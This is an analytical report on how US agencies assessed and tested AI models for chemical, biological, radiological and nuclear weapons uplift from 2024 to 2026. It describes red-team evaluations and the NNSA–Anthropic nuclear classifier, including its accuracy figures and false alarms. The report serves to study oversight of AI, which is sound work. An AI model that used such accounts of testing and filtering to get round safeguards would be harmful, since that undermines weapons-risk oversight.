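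China's AI and its weapons appear under separate headings one page apart. The U.S. Intelligence Community expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception, fake news and "attack networks", and treated biotechnology mainly as an economic ambition. The pages on Russia also discuss AI and weapons separately. Analysts wrote that Russia's chemical and biological threat was "expanding" and mentioned research institutes and attacks in Ukraine, while the AI passage covers deepfakes and anti-drone equipment.

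The 2024 edition stated that China "probably" had capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. The 2025 edition changed "probably" to "most likely" without explanation, and the 2026 edition changed it back. "Most likely" is not a term on the official US scale for expressing likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate rose for a year or only the wording changed.

### The AI and weapons sections of March 2026

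The technology chapter of the 2026 edition pairs AI with quantum computing and no longer covers biotechnology. On pages 12 and 13, the U.S. Intelligence Community described AI largely as a source of national advantage. It stated that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars and "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design".

"Weapons" most naturally means conventional arms here, because the sentence is about the defence industry and goes on to mention cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, though the word could include chemical or biological weapons. The sentence is close to what Clapper wrote in 2016. Immediately afterwards, analysts raised the risk of "AI autonomy" and wanted humans to keep control of the machines. The section does not address the separate problem of people deliberately using AI to do harm. The only rival it names is China, as a competitor for leadership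 in AI.

Pages 17 to 19 cover weapons of mass destruction. Analysts attributed the growth of these arsenals to rivalry between states, and discussed China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and India. They judged that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological agents. They added that state programmes were also pursuing "advanced technologies", and gave industrial processes and bioenergy as examples. The recurring sentence about biotechnology follows.

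The section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI, and the section on AI does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

One sentence on page 18 may refer to AI, but nothing in the text shows that it does. Analysts wrote that the development of "these dual-use technologies" makes it harder for the agencies to detect progress in weapons programmes. Before that point, the paragraph mentions only delivery systems and options for using weapons, so it is unclear what "these" refers to. An editor may have cut an earlier sentence, or the drafting may be loose.

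### What the silence can and cannot mean

The simplest explanation is that the agencies did not regard AI-assisted CBRN weapons as one of the most direct and serious threats of the following year. They could have held this view whether they expected the weapons to be a grave danger in 2028 or thought the idea was overblown.

The assessments could also omit the subject because the information is secret or because the agencies lack it. A foreign laboratory that consults an AI model leaves fewer traces than one that builds a factory, and the U.S. Intelligence Community admitted that it had difficulty detecting dual-use work.

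Editorial priorities also affect what the assessments include. In 2023 ODNI wrote that violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives, chiefly white supremacists, posed "the most lethal threat to U.S. persons". The 2024 edition still had a passage on them, but the 2025 and 2026 editions have none, and neither includes a finding that the danger had passed. Topics can evidently leave the report without any published judgement that they have become less serious, so the disappearance of the 2024 phrase about chemical weapons is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about it.

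A rough calculation with invented figures shows how weak this omission is as evidence of what the agencies privately think. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that they consider the danger serious. If they do, there might still be a 70% chance that they would leave it out of the public report, for the reasons above. If they don't, the chance of leaving it out might be 95%. The omission should then lower the reader's estimate that they consider the danger serious from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%.

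It is still fair to criticize the omission. Congress wanted a public account of worldwide threats, and the 2026 edition covers AI, biotechnology and weapons without addressing whether AI affects the other two. A sentence saying that the agencies saw little risk, or that they disagreed, would have been informative and would not obviously have endangered a source.

The standard reply is that a short public report focused on the near term was never meant to be complete. In 2024 the U.S. Intelligence Community called its report "not an exhaustive assessment of all global challenges". The 2026 foreword has no such disclaimer, but it urges caution about "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us".

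The reply's point about length is sound, since any 34-page report will leave out important subjects. The argument from the one-year focus is less convincing, because the U.S. Intelligence Community did not keep to it. It projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also gave about half a page to quantum computers that could break today's encryption, while conceding that nobody had built one and that the timing was unclear. The report therefore had room for a sentence on AI and biology, even if the danger were years away.

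Hearings can fill some of these gaps, because members of Congress choose their own questions. Opening statements are less likely to, since they have to cover as many topics as the report in less time. Haines (2023), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*, discussed four hostile states and then transnational issues, including emerging technologies, climate change and terrorism.

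When the annual report omits the subject, other parts of the government may still publish on it. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, issued a separate report on AI and CBRN threats in 2024.

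## The US homeland security report of 2024 on AI and CBRN threats

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write the report. The order gave federal agencies a long set of instructions about AI, including a part on CBRN weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024. DHS published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

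### What Biden asked for

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI "to enable the development or production of CBRN threats" and how AI might help counter those threats. The Secretary was to consult experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies, universities and outside organisations that test models. The report had to assess "the types of AI models that may present CBRN risks" and recommend ways to regulate or oversee those models.

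Biden's order called for a study of the technology and the rules around it. He did not ask for a threat assessment covering who wanted such weapons or how likely an attack was, which explains much of what the report lacks.

The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model that is good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The first such task it listed was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. But the definition covered only models that were trained on broad data and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It would exclude a small program trained only on protein data, even one that was very useful to a weapons designer.

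Biden also told the White House science office to set standards for how companies that make DNA to order screen their sales. Agencies that fund biological research were to require grant holders to buy from companies that followed the standards, and DHS was to stress-test the screening. Federal agencies were also to check whether publishing government data could help someone build CBRN weapons, for instance by training an AI model on it. The Pentagon was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and other agencies received testing duties.

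### Expert opinion more than intelligence

Congress created the office under a 2018 law, according to DHS's *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024). Its job was to prevent and detect CBRN attacks inside the United States. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said the office had worked with the four kinds of expert Biden listed. Georgia Tech, which the head of the office visited that September, also lists think tanks and the White House science office. Neither list includes the Director of National Intelligence. Biden named the Director as someone to consult on DNA screening and the review of government data, so the Director's absence from the instructions for this report looks deliberate.

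One of the recommendations also suggests that agencies were not yet routinely sharing intelligence on AI-specific CBRN topics. The office wanted them to add these topics to their "regular actionable intelligence and threat information sharing", as quoted by MeriTalk.

In the interview *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover asked Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran the office, which kind of weapon worried her most. She replied that she did not want to reveal "too many secrets" about the threats. This is the one hint that the report drew on classified information. Callahan evidently had access to such information, as anyone in her post would, but her answer doesn't show that her staff used it in the report. The report seems to rest mainly on expert opinion.

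Expert opinion has a weakness here, because some of the experts worked for the companies whose products the office was assessing. These companies knew their models best but also had an interest in the outcome. The academics and outside testers may have balanced that interest.

The main press accounts of the report, by MeriTalk, FedScoop, Nextgov/FCW and Axios, mention no plots, arrests or model test results. Reporters would probably have led with a real case if the office had supplied one. They could more easily have overlooked test results, and the office may well have heard about some, since Biden had told DHS to consult experts in order "to evaluate AI model capabilities".

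### Claims about capability and claims about attackers

The office's central finding was that AI could make chemical and biological attacks easier to prepare. The table separates officials' claims about AI from their claims about attackers. Its wording comes from Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), except for the last row, which is from Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

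| Claim | Subject | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI tools lower the barrier to information about making and delivering chemical and biological weapons | Capability | "Could" |
| Remote-controlled laboratories let attackers do physical work from a distance, perhaps anonymously | Capability | "Could" |
| AI combines with gaps in security rules to produce dangerous research, deliberate or accidental | Capability | "Could" |
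| AI affects the "means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack" | Capability and outcome | "May", "over time" |
| New risks arise from "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks" | Capability of unnamed attackers | "May" |

Nearly everything in the table is about capability. The attackers are "malign actors", with no group, country or motive specified. Neither "may" nor "could" is on the American probability scale.

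The last claim is the boldest. "May" applies to the new risks, but the sentence presents the attackers' "enhanced ability" as a fact. The claim also covers conducting attacks as well as thinking them up, which is hard to reconcile with the office's own view that access to a laboratory remained a hurdle. Bloomberg Government's reporter dropped the "may" and wrote that AI "can make it easier for adversaries to deploy catastrophic weapons".

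The remote-controlled laboratories are the most interesting item because they bear on production, the step where a chatbot alone helps least. These "cloud labs" run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Customers don't need their own laboratory and may need less manual skill. But a cloud lab has staff and records and can refuse an order, so the authorities could catch an attacker there. The office therefore asked for closer oversight of access to these labs.

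Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that the office also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models suffered from high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data. Officials expected further development to improve accuracy. These flaws offered some protection in 2024, but the office's reasoning implies that it was temporary.

### Gaps in the rules and uneven testing

The office found "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement. It also noted that the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research, as quoted in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Oversight was spread across agencies, which made it harder to share information.

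On testing, the report found that developers had set up their own evaluations and "red teams", groups that try to make a model produce harmful output, but their methods varied and so did their access to experts on CBRN weapons. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, identified this as the report's main point. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies meant well but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

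Uneven testing makes results hard to compare. If one company reports that its model gave no dangerous help and another reports that its model gave some, the second model may be more dangerous, or the second company may have had better chemists testing it. A company without weapons experts could also pass its own test by asking easy questions. The finding that testing is uneven is probably the best supported in the report, since the office had spoken to the companies and could compare their methods.

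### Chatbots and biological design tools

Officials treated general chatbots and specialised scientific software as different problems. For chatbots, they wanted the government to write standard test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. Setting such a standard is difficult because a published list of forbidden answers would be an information hazard.

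Biological design tools are programs trained on biological data that predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. The office focused on who could get access to these tools and to large models built specifically for biology or chemistry. It called for "granular release practices", meaning detailed rules on which parts of the code and the trained model a developer should publish. It also wanted stricter checks on customers who use biological design software or programs that work out how to make a given chemical.

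It makes sense to distinguish chatbots from design tools. A chatbot mostly helps someone who lacks knowledge, and it can decline to answer. A design tool mostly helps someone who already has scientific training, and testing its output reveals less because the output may look the same whether the user is developing a medicine or something harmful. Biden had asked which types of model might present CBRN risks, and the press accounts give these categories as the answer, without ranking them or naming any model.

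The accounts conflict on open models. According to Axios, the report argued that such models "will make it easier for bad actors" to engineer pathogens. Callahan told Nover that her staff had "talked a little bit about open-source, but that wasn't the focus". She was more concerned with the data that went into a model than with how its developer released it.

### Why nuclear weapons are nearly absent

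Despite its title, the report is mostly about chemical and biological threats. Callahan gave two reasons for this in a May 2024 interview published by FedScoop, *DHS official*. First, chemical and biological information is widely available on the open internet, where AI developers can collect it, while nuclear research is often kept on closed or classified networks. Second, the Department of Energy, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats and AI.

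She also told Nover that this order of priority reflected how mature the technology was. It is not a finding that nuclear attacks matter less or that AI cannot contribute to them.

The public got almost no information about radiological weapons, and perhaps neither report covered them. Callahan said her office had "ceded" both radiological and nuclear questions to the Department of Energy, but that department's spokesperson mentioned only "nuclear threats".

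### How Callahan described the danger

Callahan was calmer in interviews than the headlines suggested. In April, when DHS had released only a fact sheet, Nextgov/FCW's headline was *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). FedScoop introduced its May interview with her as a warning that AI could "invent new pathogens". In the published transcript, which FedScoop edited for length, she talks about keeping attackers away from "known recipes for pathogens" and never predicts that AI will invent new pathogens.

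She told Nover that "AI is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors," which is firmer than the "could" that Nextgov/FCW reported from the document. But in the same interview she described herself as "more sanguine now, having done a deeper dive into AI". She said that turning an idea into a physical weapon was still hard and that the companies were cooperating.

In her most quoted comparison, made in May, Callahan reported that using ChatGPT was "like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder", and that future models might be more like a graduate student. She attributed this to what "they say" and cited no test. The comparison is a rough measure of uplift for a beginner, since an undergraduate could offer a professional little help. It is also about knowledge, since most undergraduates have limited laboratory experience.

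Her only time estimate was that the danger of AI's help extending beyond the screen into the real world was "probably the … three-to-five-year risk", and she said it would "hopefully" "still" be hard even then. Counting from May 2024, that means roughly 2027 to 2029, so the lack of incidents since then does not contradict her estimate. In September 2024, according to Georgia Tech's account of her visit, AI was not yet advanced enough to help the average person build such a weapon.

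Two of her remarks seem to contradict each other, but one is about the steps within a single attack and the other is about many attacks. She told Nover that officials wanted "pathway defeat", which means putting obstacles at several stages so that an attacker fails at one of them. At Georgia Tech she said that defenders must never make a mistake, while "the bad guys only have to be right once". Several obstacles help a great deal against one attacker, but much less against many. Suppose, using invented figures, that the authorities have three independent chances to stop each attacker, and each works half the time. A single attacker gets past all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. With ten attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%.

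### The recommendations

The office's main proposals, as FedScoop, Nextgov/FCW and MeriTalk reported them, were to:

- keep sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which developers could train AI
- create a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
- give model testers training on CBRN threats, provided they pass background checks or obtain security clearances
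- protect trained models from theft by "non-state and state actors"
- offer "safe harbor" to people who report a vulnerability, so that they need not fear prosecution
- agree across government on which information about AI and CBRN weapons to classify

Callahan conceded to FedScoop that a lot of the information covered by the data proposal is already on the internet, where it is "going to be very hard to protect". Restrictions would work better for subscription databases and for data that scientists have not yet published.

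Biden had asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" models, and the office had found gaps in the rules, but Callahan said it was not seeking new powers or regulations "in the first instance". She argued that regulation tends to address "yesterday's problem" and that existing laws on exports, intellectual property and foreign investment already gave the government plenty of tools. She also saw the division of powers among agencies as a possible strength, because it allowed several approaches to the problem.

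Callahan's point about speed is fair, since a rule written for the chatbots of 2024 would soon have been out of date. But export controls and copyright law serve other purposes, and neither requires a company to test a model for weapons knowledge. The approach therefore depended heavily on companies keeping their voluntary promises and on officials continuing to ask. Callahan herself wanted one lapsed programme restored, the federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants.

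### What happened after January 2025

The recommendations were not binding. In June 2024 a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office would "explore how to operationalize" them through existing government groups and would add AI to its threat and risk assessments. Seven months later President Donald Trump revoked the executive order. The revocation ended the policy that the report was written to support, though the report itself contained no rules to repeal.

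Individual recommendations are hard to trace after that, but voluntary testing survived in some form. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of Trump's later Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service found that federal policy still relied largely on voluntary evaluations, now with an emphasis on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

The office was already vulnerable. It needed a new authorisation from Congress in 2023, which Senator Rand Paul held up. Talking Points Memo later reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was on the verge of closing it. In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (listed on congress.wiki) to keep the office open until February 2027, but the bill did not move beyond introduction.

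Congress instead accepted the administration's plan to dismantle the office, in the law that funded DHS for fiscal year 2026. Legis1, a legislative news service, called this the administration's "one major concession" from a Congress that had rejected many of its other proposals for the department. By May the office no longer existed, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026). Its staff, money and duties went to other parts of DHS, with the training group moving to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary.

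Coyle, who writes about chemical security, thought some of the transfers made sense. For example, border officers use radiation detectors, so their agency could logically own them. But he expected the work to lose influence without an assistant secretary to speak for it. The loss may be greater for AI than for detectors, because equipment can be transferred intact, while the 2024 report depended on a small group of people who knew both the weapons and the companies.

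The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* described the government's revival of biosecurity work, after earlier cuts, amid fears of AI-enabled attacks. In September 2026 the department's science directorate announced plans for "large investments" in detecting biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). Officials there said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink detection (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). Detection is useful whether or not an attacker used AI, but it takes effect later than most of the measures the office had proposed.

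### The Homeland Threat Assessments

DHS has also prepared a Homeland Threat Assessment each year since 2020, which is where it would be expected to judge who might carry out an attack. It released the 2025 edition on 2 October 2024, about five months after finishing the AI report. According to the summary in Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*, domestic extremists and criminals were the most likely to carry out a CBRN attack. This ranks them against other attackers but does not indicate how likely any attack is. The summary mentions AI only as a means of producing disinformation.

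The 2024 report and the 2025 assessment would be more useful together. A knowledgeable chatbot might make the most difference to domestic extremists and criminals, because they often act alone or in small groups without scientific support. DHS may have considered whether AI changed its view of them, but the summary does not address the question.

Klippenstein's *Leaked Doc* describes a draft of the 2026 edition that DHS had marked "For Official Use Only" and had not released when he wrote. In the draft, DHS put violent extremism by Americans first among the threats and expressed concern about mass-casualty attacks. The article has nothing on AI and CBRN weapons, but Klippenstein was writing about domestic terrorism and may have left out any material on them in the draft.

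A bill in Congress, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, would require DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to report every year for five years on terrorists' use of generative AI, according to congress.wiki. They would have to review the previous year's incidents, including any attempt to use generative AI for CBRN weapons. Representative August Pfluger introduced the bill in February 2025, and it last advanced in November 2025. The reviews would supply evidence about real attackers, which the public accounts of the 2024 report lack. However, the bill is aimed at foreign terrorists and might miss the domestic extremists whom DHS considered more likely to use such weapons.

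## The US national security memorandum of October 2024 and the secret tests it ordered

In its 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that AI companies used different methods to test their models for weapons knowledge and had uneven access to experts. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, ordered the government to do more testing of its own, some of it in secret. Executive Order 14110 had called for the memorandum.

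### A document made of orders

NSM-25 is a presidential memorandum, which tells agencies what to do. Unlike a threat assessment, it didn't need to include judgements about who is dangerous or how likely an attack is, and it contains few of them. One judgement, about theft, uses a firm probability term: foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American advances in AI. On weapons, the White House used no probability term and referred only to chemical and biological risks that "could emerge from AI" and capabilities that "might pose a threat to national security".

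The orders in NSM-25 show that officials thought the risk was worth measuring, but not how large they thought it was. Officials wanted permanent test facilities, yearly reports to the President and the use of nuclear secrets, which would be a lot of effort for a risk they considered trivial. But people also order tests when they don't know the answer, and a test can be worth running even if it will probably find nothing, provided the danger would be grave.

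The memorandum's classified annex may contain more detail. According to the public text, the annex covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Officials told reporters that it "primarily addresses adversary threats", according to a news report carried by SpaceDaily. US officials usually use "adversary" to mean a hostile state, so the annex may name countries where the public text refers only to "deliberate" threats. It is unclear from either description whether the annex covers CBRN weapons.

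### Who was to test for what

Biden divided the work by type of weapon. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Department of Commerce, would lead unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. The tests would cover subjects including biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the White House explicitly excluded nuclear risk. It assigned that to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The department also received radiological risk, which Mary Ellen Callahan of DHS had said her office "ceded" to it.

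| Tests | Who leads | Secrecy | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological, before release | US AI Safety Institute | Unclassified | At least two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025, first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological, with secret knowledge | Energy, DHS and the institute plan; Energy runs a pilot | Classified | Plan by 22 May 2025, pilot by 21 July 2025 |

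The White House set the deadlines at 120 to 270 days, and the table shows them as dates. All of them fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

The tests of companies' models were voluntary, because the order to test two models before release was "subject to private sector cooperation". The NNSA had 30 days to complete its initial evaluation of a model, but that period began only when the agency received the model "at an appropriate classification level". A model could therefore be on public sale for months before the 30 days began.

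The White House wanted automated tests that staff would update regularly and a way for experts to probe models by hand. The NNSA was to test models without modification and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable. The second kind of test matters most for open models, because an attacker can retrain them too.

The institute and the Department of Energy each had to report to the President within 270 days and at least once a year after that, summarising their findings, any need for corrective action and the adequacy of their own methods. The White House did not order a public version of either report.

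### Where officials thought secrets were necessary

A tester has to know the right answer to mark a model's response. In nuclear weapon design, many right answers are "restricted data", secret information protected by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so a physicist without a security clearance might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible error. Most of the relevant biology and chemistry is in published journals, so civilian scientists can mark those answers. Officials evidently thought that useful testing in these fields could begin without secret information.

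The memorandum called for classified chemical and biological tests in addition to open science, but it was less specific about how to run them than about nuclear tests. It gave the NNSA 120 days to build a working system for nuclear testing, while the agencies responsible for the chemical and biological tests had 210 days to write a plan. DHS was to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible.

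The tests could look suspicious from abroad, so the plan had to include safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the work for "offensive capability development". Treaties forbid the United States to develop biological or chemical weapons, and a secret laboratory that checks whether AI can help design one could look a lot like one that is designing such a weapon. The AI tests concerning nuclear weapons are less of a problem, since the United States openly has nuclear weapons.

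DHS also had to supply information about threats and help interpret the results. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction was the obvious source of expertise for both tasks, but the office no longer existed by May 2026.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented case began before Biden signed the memorandum. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By November the tests had moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled five months earlier, and the NNSA had permission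 to continue them until February 2025.

After about a year, the two sides began to build a safeguard. They produced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

Anthropic described the process when it announced the classifier in August 2025. The NNSA used its test findings to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tried it on invented conversations, some worrying and some harmless. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

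The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, which in turn could not share its users' private conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Anthropic published three results from this preliminary testing:

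- The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations.
- It raised no false alarms about harmless ones.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly.

Anthropic did not give the mix of conversations in the test, but it can be calculated from these figures. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were worrying conversations it missed. It missed 5.2% of the worrying conversations, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of all the conversations were worrying (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were 300 conversations, about 219 were worrying and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

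Eighty-one harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81 (0.964⁸¹).

Small error rates matter because very few people who ask about nuclear physics are building a bomb. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 10 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

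The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Software that reviews several flagged conversations together then classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported that it "performed well" on real traffic but published no accuracy figure, and said only that it monitored "a percentage" of conversations.

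Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier could distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from "a spy probing it for secrets". Anthropic's claim was narrower. The classifier labels conversations and cannot identify who is typing, so it would not distinguish a spy who asked a student's questions from a student.

More importantly, the three figures measure how well a filter recognises a dangerous conversation, not uplift. The NNSA did test whether Claude could help someone make a weapon, but those results are secret. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote: "We do not publish the results of these evaluations". Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, so its decisions about these risks depend on the NNSA's tests, from which it receives "only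 high-level metrics and guidance".

### From safety institute to standards centre

Donald Trump returned to the presidency three months after Biden signed NSM-25. LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but that national security policy tends to change less between presidents than other policy does. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at once but left the memorandum alone for more than 16 months.

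In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, re-established the agency in charge of the unclassified tests as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, assigned the centre to work with leading American developers. Its most recent publications use another name, shortened to CAISSI, and use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI.

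The institute continued testing models after "safety" was dropped from its name. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These are three of the subjects Biden had assigned to the institute, and the focus still does not include nuclear risk.

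The centre has published evaluations of several Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from any Chinese company when the model was released in November 2025. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026, NIST described a method that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single level of ability, which shows how far one model lags behind another.

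One of those benchmarks, FrontierScience, includes difficult questions in chemistry and biology. A good score means a model knows a lot of science, which is some reason for concern if anyone can download the model. But the benchmark does not compare people who have the model with people who don't, so it cannot measure uplift either.

American developers have to give the centre access before it can test an unreleased model, and they might be less willing if they expected it to publish unflattering results. The centre doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test an open Chinese model, because anyone can download it. This may explain why the published evaluations are mainly of Chinese models. As a result, Americans have official reports on foreign models but very little on the American models that most of them use.

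For example, CAISI and other government experts spent a week testing how well Claude Opus 4.6 could help biologists "in a national security context". Anthropic described the exercise in one short paragraph of the system card and gave no result.

The centre is now seeking public comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance on evaluating the uplift that AI provides. Good guidance would let outsiders judge a published test, but it would not give them access to the secret ones.

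### The end of the memorandum

In early June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. Every deadline in the table passed while NSM-25 was still formally in force, but that does not prove that agencies met them. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Trump told senior officials in January 2025 to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI. Some officials may therefore have treated the testing orders as lapsed.

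The public text of the new memorandum does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Trump ordered new testing methods, but mainly to establish whether the government's own AI systems are reliable and secure. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, which could include its use in weapons programmes. A new classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain testing orders.

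The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 "outdated" and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces depend on single suppliers. These complaints are about how the government buys and uses AI, and do not amount to a finding that the weapons tests were unnecessary or that the danger had passed.

Trump had signed an executive order on AI security a few days earlier that does require secret tests. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", but that process covers models' "advanced cyber capabilities", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Daily Security Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order for National Security Review of AI Models* noted that the order does not require officials to publish what they find.

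No law or order in these documents stops the NNSA from testing models, since the Department of Energy was doing so before NSM-25. But its work with Anthropic faces an obstacle. PBS reported that in February 2026, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include "test and evaluation arrangements". Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes the waiver provision as a way to keep a newer Claude model in use at the National Security Agency. Waivers could also cover the nuclear tests.

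On 4 October 2026, a few days after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The chairman's appointment suggests a broad remit, because the commission deals with competition and consumer protection.

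Clayton's office also produces the annual threat assessment, which in 2026 did not connect AI with CBRN weapons. He is now well placed to get an answer from the agencies and publish it. But Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include weapons laboratories, although Clayton can reach them through the government.

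No results of the classified CBRN tests are publicly known. The closest public information is the nuclear classifier's accuracy figures and the centre's general science scores.

### Whether the public should see the results

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. According to the institute, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier protects nothing if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

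Khlaaf may underestimate what a model can do with public information. A capable model might work out something the government keeps secret by combining published physics and engineering. The NNSA's tests were meant to answer questions like whether Claude can do this, but Anthropic cannot publish the results, so neither the company nor Khlaaf can use them as evidence.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a good test from a poor one. An announcement that government experts have examined a model sounds reassuring whatever they found. The company benefits from the reassurance and the agency from appearing useful, yet neither has to reveal how hard the questions were or what score would have caused alarm.

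The usual defence of secrecy is that a published test could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask. A high official score would also give a beginner good reason to trust the model's answers.

This is a convincing reason to withhold questions, answers and, in the nuclear case, probably the scores of individual models, but a less convincing reason to publish nothing. Anthropic reported a trial in the same system card that omits the government's results. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours on a planning task, and those with access to Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but experts judged none of the plans likely to succeed. Readers learn something about uplift from this without getting instructions. The British government's AI Security Institute also publishes results on biology and chemistry.

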